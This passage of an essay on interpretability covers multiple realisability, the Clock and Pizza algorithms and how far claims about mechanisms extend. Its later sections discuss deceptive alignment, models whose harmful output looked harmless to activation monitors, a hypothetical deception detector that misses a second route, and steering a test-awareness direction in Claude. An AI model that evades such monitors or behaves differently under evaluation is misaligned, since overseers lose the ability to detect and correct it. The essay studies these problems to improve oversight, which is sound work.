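Two of the sorting algorithms start by putting the list in order. One then checks that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal, and the other checks that odd and even numbers alternate. They are the same algorithm if we describe both as "sort, then check the pattern", but different if we also specify which pattern to check.

Sun and Toneva prove that some such choice is unavoidable. If we call two networks equivalent whenever they share an interpretation at *any* level of description, then all networks with the same outputs on a task are equivalent. This is because we can always describe a network as a single step that turns the input into the output, and networks with the same outputs share that description. Counting mechanisms would then be the same as counting behaviours, and the exclusion and two-case chips would have the same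 mechanism.

At the opposite extreme, the description could include every detail of a network's computation. Two networks would then share a mechanism only if they had exactly the same weights, which separately trained networks almost never do. Useful descriptions fall between these extremes.

This puts the philosophers' problem of grain into mathematical terms. Once we have specified the variables and how they may correspond to a network's activations, there is a fact about whether the same interpretation fits two networks, so the number of mechanisms isn't merely a matter of opinion. But the claim that two networks share "the same mechanism" is incomplete until we specify these things.

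### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers can write down the proposed algorithms exactly. In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a limit, like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59.

After training, the networks they describe in detail represent each number *a* as a point on a circle:

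E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k determines how far round the circle each step goes. On an ordinary clock, with 12 in place of 59 and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees.

In the *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, the network adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

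sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

Clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is highest when c equals a + b, because the cosine of 0 is 1.

The *Pizza* algorithm begins with the same two points but takes their average. The midpoint lies inside the circle:

(E(a) + E(b)) ÷ 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this point depends on half the sum, so the network's MLP block doubles the angle. (If the first factor is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, but doubling the angle gives the same result.) The scores are then:

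Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes no difference to which answer scores highest unless it is zero, but it makes the scores weaker for numbers that are far apart on the circle. Here are three sums on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
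|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

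"The Clock and the Pizza" compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention gives fixed weight to both numbers, and presents two main kinds of evidence that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are different. The first is how well each algorithm's formula fits the network's scores. On each of the three main circles of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The second is how the scores respond to small changes in the two points. The Pizza algorithm only averages the points, so moving either one has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

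*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) questions how much this distinction tells us. It points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step only by listing the MLP block's outputs for every possible input. The Pizza algorithm therefore specifies that the block doubles the angle but not how, so two networks could both follow it and still double the angle in different ways.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, based on the *Chinese remainder theorem*. By this theorem, we can sometimes identify a number from its remainders alone. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The networks do an approximate version of this. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons with k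 = 15 responds at intervals of 59 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.93, so a neuron that is strongly active for one number is also active for the numbers 4 above and below it. This group can only narrow the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, but groups with other intervals eliminate most of that set. Neurons in a Clock network combine in the same way, despite lower-level differences.

These findings are compatible. At the level of the remainder theorem, the networks share one algorithm. If the description includes how they combine the two points, they use two algorithms, because one kind of network multiplies the points and the other averages them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also describes both kinds as starting from the same circular representations and differing in what they do with them next.

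The shared description helps explain why both kinds of network use several circles. Shapiro's dilemma would lead us not to expect an informative generalisation like this about two different realisers. But the shared description isn't enough to predict how the networks differ. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers separated by certain distances, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. To predict this difference, we need to know which algorithm each network uses.

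A large language model may use one method for several kinds of modular addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, rather than a separate mechanism for each. It adds that phrases such as "the addition circuit" hide some of the complexity. In another of its examples, what researchers call a single feature for a medical condition is a group of internal representations that differ slightly in content but play roughly the same role.

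## What a claim that ties a behaviour to a mechanism can support

Researchers usually look for the mechanism behind a behaviour to use it, for instance to predict what a model will do or to detect harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. One reason to hope so is that purely behavioural safety measures can miss *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. But if a behaviour can have several mechanisms, a researcher who has found one may still miss the behaviour when another produces it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

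### The case against relying on mechanisms

Matt Farr and colleagues take the most pessimistic view in *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), an article on the website of Groundless. A *substrate*, in their sense, is roughly whatever a computation runs on, from the design of the network to the hardware. They criticise the belief that researchers can break an AI system into causal parts and reconstruct precise explanations of its behaviour from them. They think safety work based on this belief makes two assumptions:

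1. The structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for researchers' methods to keep working.
2. Facts about that structure are a reliable basis for claims about safety.

Self-repair after ablation has been cited as evidence against the second assumption, as has research in which models produced harmful output while their activations looked harmless to monitors. This has been called the multiple realisability of neural computations. If many different internal states can lead to the same harmful output, learning to recognise some of them gives little assurance about the others.

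They argue against the first by describing ways the substrate could change. Suppose researchers have trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that identifies a property from a model's activations, to detect planning. If developers then give the model tools and an external memory, part of its plan may be in a text file, where the probe can't detect it. The architecture could also change. Researchers had to adapt their transformer tools before they could use them on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, even though it performs a computation mathematically equivalent to a form of attention.

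In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the chip were essential even though nothing connected them to the path from input to output, because they affected neighbouring parts electromagnetically. An explanation based on the wiring diagram alone would therefore have got the mechanism wrong.

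Most of these cases involve variation across systems or over time. They are good reasons to repeat an analysis whenever a system changes, but they don't show that the analysis of the present system is mistaken. The finding about monitors is closer to Horgan's suggestion because it doesn't require any change in the model's structure, but it doesn't establish that the harmful output had several mechanisms. A monitor may detect a sign that usually accompanies harmful output but plays no part in producing it. If that sign disappears, the monitor fails even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

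The monitor fails in either case, so the practical warning still holds, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the monitor was detecting only a sign of the mechanism, researchers should look for something closer to the mechanism itself. If the model has several mechanisms, they may need a monitor for each.

Particular mechanisms can be worth studying even if they can vary, and Farr and colleagues don't claim otherwise. McGrath and Russin (2024) make a similar point about brains in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*. Chess pieces can be plastic figures or coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn isn't a matter of having a certain shape. But shape can still help if we have to work out the rules by watching people play. On an ordinary board, the pieces in the front row all look alike, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way, even though a set of coconuts might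 not provide that clue.

This is a good reply to the stronger conclusion, but it helps less with safety. The observer learns the rules, which are the same for every chess set. A safety researcher may have to recognise the pieces, and learning to recognise plastic pawns doesn't help with recognising coconuts used as pawns.

### The pragmatist reply

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems for their importance to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, tests that stand in for the real goal. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, a member of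 the team and one of the field's founders, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

For a pragmatist, an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control what a model does. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations, and adding a multiple of it to the activations, which is called *steering*, stops the model from giving dangerous advice. Suppose this also works on thousands of prompts that weren't used to find the direction. If someone then finds a different direction that works equally well, the first is still just as useful.

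Williams and colleagues also make a philosophical case for this view. They question the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". They discuss *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Researchers often see this as a problem because they expect one correct list of features. But biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without thinking that only one is the true level of description. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

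Under this standard, some decompositions are still better than others. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of the Google DeepMind team, describes a hypothetical network that represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. A sparse autoencoder with too many features might learn all nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square", and miss the six simpler features. The nine combinations would describe the activations well, but they would hide that the network handles colour and shape separately. Someone who wanted to change the colour without changing the shape would do better with the six simpler features.

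Pragmatists can also point to two practical successes that don't seem to have depended on showing that a mechanism was unique. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, the family of networks that includes Mamba. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their method for studying image classifiers to find one that outperformed all others at the time.

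### Broad and deep explanations

An argument Putnam made in 1975 seems at first to favour explanations that ignore the details of a mechanism. He described a board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this and that the positions of the particles do not, since the particles could have been arranged in many other ways with the same result.

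Sober disagrees. A description of all the particles may be far longer than anyone wants, but it is still an explanation. He contrasts it with the claim that the peg fits through only one hole because it is green, which is wrong because the colour makes no causal difference. Sober also considers smoking. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, "smoking causes cancer" covers them all, but chemists who identify the carcinogen in one kind of cigarette still help to explain why its smokers fall ill.

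Putnam had already argued that general explanations are objectively better because scientists are looking for laws. Sober answers that there may also be laws about the particles, and laws that connect the particles with sizes and shapes. A general explanation has more breadth, while an explanation in terms of a particular realiser has more depth. Scientists want both, and the aims of science don't make either kind of explanation always preferable.

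The claim that GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name and copies the other one is broad, since it covers most prompts whichever name comes first. The account of the "second item" signal covers only prompts in which the recipient comes second, but it goes deeper because it identifies the heads that produce the signal. Someone can use the broad claim to predict the model's answers, but to monitor or alter the computation they need the deeper account and need to know which prompts it leaves out.

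### A detector that works on one route

An invented example shows what can go wrong if researchers ignore the realisers. Suppose that a model can produce deceptive answers by two routes, A and B, and that nobody knows this. A detector that reads the model's activations catches 95% of the deceptive answers produced by route A and 10% of those produced by route B. Its overall success depends on how often the model uses each route:

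detection rate = (share of answers by route A × 95%) + (share of answers by route B × 10%)

| | In testing: 80% by route A, 20% by route B | In use: 30% by route A, 70% by route B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught on route A | 76% | 28.5% |
| Caught on route B | 2% | 7% |
| **Total caught** | **78%** | **35.5%** |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its detection rate falls by more than half because users' prompts lead the model to use route B more often than the developers' test prompts did.

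The developers can't tell from the score of 78% that there are two routes, because a model with a single mechanism would give the same score if the detector missed 22% of deceptive answers at random. In that case, the score would not depend on the mix of prompts. The missed answers are more informative. Out of 1,000 deceptive answers in testing, the detector misses 40 from route A and 180 from route B, so route B accounts for about 82% of the misses but only 20% of the answers. If most of the misses came from long conversations, for example, the developers would have reason to suspect a second route there. They would still have to check, because a single mechanism might be harder to detect in long conversations.

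Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue against pragmatists that success on a proxy task tells us about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Their examples of methods that worked in testing and then failed include probes based on sparse autoencoders, which did badly when the data changed, and edits to a model's stored facts, which disappeared when someone paraphrased the question. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, similarly warns that the harder researchers work to improve their score on a proxy, the more likely the proxy is to diverge from what it was supposed to measure.

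A pragmatist can accept all this and still deny that explanations have to be unique. The developers in the example need to test the detector on many kinds of prompt, report the results for each kind and find out whether users' prompts resemble the ones tested. They don't need to prove that A and B are the only routes, but they can't treat 78% as a fixed property of the detector.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

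Another response is to keep making claims about mechanisms but to state exactly how far they extend. Joshi and colleagues defend a version of this position. It requires separating several claims that a phrase like "the circuit for deception" runs together:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This component affects the behaviour. | Changing the component changes the behaviour more than changing random components does. |
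| This circuit suffices for the behaviour on these inputs. | Run on its own, the circuit gives the full network's answers on new prompts of the same kind. |
| This circuit is necessary. | The behaviour fails when researchers disable the circuit and let the rest of the network respond. |
| This is the only mechanism. | A search through a stated class of alternatives finds no others, given a rule for when two circuits count as the same. |
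| The same holds in other models. | The tests succeed in a sample of other models, and researchers specify what has to match. |

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. If either of two switches can turn on a lamp, each is sufficient but not necessary, and the reverse is true if both have to be on. The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues say patching can show that a set of components is sufficient to *shift* a model's output. That is a version of the first claim in the table, and it is much weaker than the claim that a circuit can produce the behaviour alone.

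Necessity is hard to test. A component that normally produces the right answer may be unnecessary, because other components can compensate when it is removed (self-repair). The result can also depend on how the component is ablated, so a claim of necessity should specify the ablation method.

The claim that a circuit is the only mechanism for a behaviour needs the most evidence. Exhaustive searches of tiny XOR networks found thousands of explanations. Transfer tests may also miss a route that a model uses only for other prompts. A researcher can still defend a narrower claim, such as that no circuit with fewer than 50 connections does equally well on these prompts.

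For the claim about other models, Trott suggests five ways in which two models' components might correspond:

- They perform the same function.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They are in similar positions in the network.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

Induction heads are a promising case because they match in several of these respects across models. But Trott also points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Success in five Pythia models is good evidence about a sixth, but much weaker evidence about a model with a different design and different training data. Generalising across models doesn't require the behaviour to have a single mechanism either, since two models could share two mechanisms.

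### Matching words to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the *causal ladder* of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs. They illustrate it with refusal, the behaviour of a model that declines a harmful request:

1. **Association.** Do certain activations go with refusal? If so, we can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes it.
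2. **Intervention.** Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, we can say that intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions. We can't say that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new ways of getting round the model's safeguards.
3. **Counterfactuals.** Take one prompt on which the model gave harmful help. Would a particular change to its activations have made it refuse? A positive answer covers that prompt and doesn't automatically extend to others.

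A researcher can test a simple counterfactual claim about a network with fixed weights by running it on the same prompt twice, once with some activations changed and once without the change. A doctor can't compare the same patient with and without treatment in this way. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without further controls therefore seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. The difficulty is deciding which other activations to hold fixed and what the changed activations stand for.

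In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared where each claim's wording and the method behind it fell on the ladder. For example, an ablation experiment is on the second rung, while the phrase "the circuit" is on the third because it suggests uniqueness. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) used wording that readers could take to mean more than the method supports. The share fell to 47% when they did not count 12 claims flagged only for the word "the" or for conventional verbs. It was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64%) than in papers on practical applications (35%).

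These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original classification under human supervision. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found the problem in only 41.9% of claims. The scheme also treats the common verb "encodes" inconsistently. The study's instructions put it on the highest rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so someone who followed the checklist would count fewer overstatements. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures the risk of misreading and doesn't show that the findings are untrustworthy.

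Their checklist is useful whatever the exact percentage. Researchers use it to record what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, how they tested robustness and where the claim stops applying. A claim can become too narrow to be of interest, like a law about Sally's brain on one night in April. A developer can't do much with a result that holds for only 200 prompts in one model. But if the limits are explicit, the developer can at least see which experiment to run next.

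### Claims about deception and test awareness

Joshi and colleagues give "This feature represents the concept of deception" as an example of the strongest kind of claim. If the only evidence is that the feature tends to be active when a model gives deceptive answers, it supports a narrower claim, such as "In this model, and on these prompts, the feature's activity predicted which answers the researchers had labelled deceptive."

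Researchers also need to choose labels carefully. Williams and colleagues ask what counts as deception and whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. If researchers label every false answer as deceptive, a feature they find might only track falsehood. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with honesty. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the more formal ones, researchers can't tell from the data whether a feature represents honesty or formality. To find out, they need informal honest answers and formal dishonest ones.

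A real case concerns *test awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* cites a result about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that simple tools such as steering can reveal behaviour that more elaborate methods miss. A careful summary of the result would be "Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along a direction associated with test awareness changed its behaviour in the researchers' evaluations." That is more careful than "Researchers found the feature that makes Claude behave differently when it knows it is being tested."

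The careful version makes only the first claim in the table, that the direction affects behaviour. It leaves open whether the model normally relies on that direction, whether it could recognise a test in some other way, and whether later Claude models are similar. It uses the phrase "associated with" because test prompts may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as sounding artificial. Researchers could check this with artificial prompts that aren't tests and realistic prompts that are.

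Some researchers already write this way. Joshi and colleagues praise a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues about probes for monitoring AI systems in production. Kramár and colleagues report where the probes succeed and where they fail to generalise, but make no claim about how the model produces the behaviour the probes detect. A developer can use such a probe without knowing the mechanism, but has to keep checking it as users' prompts change.
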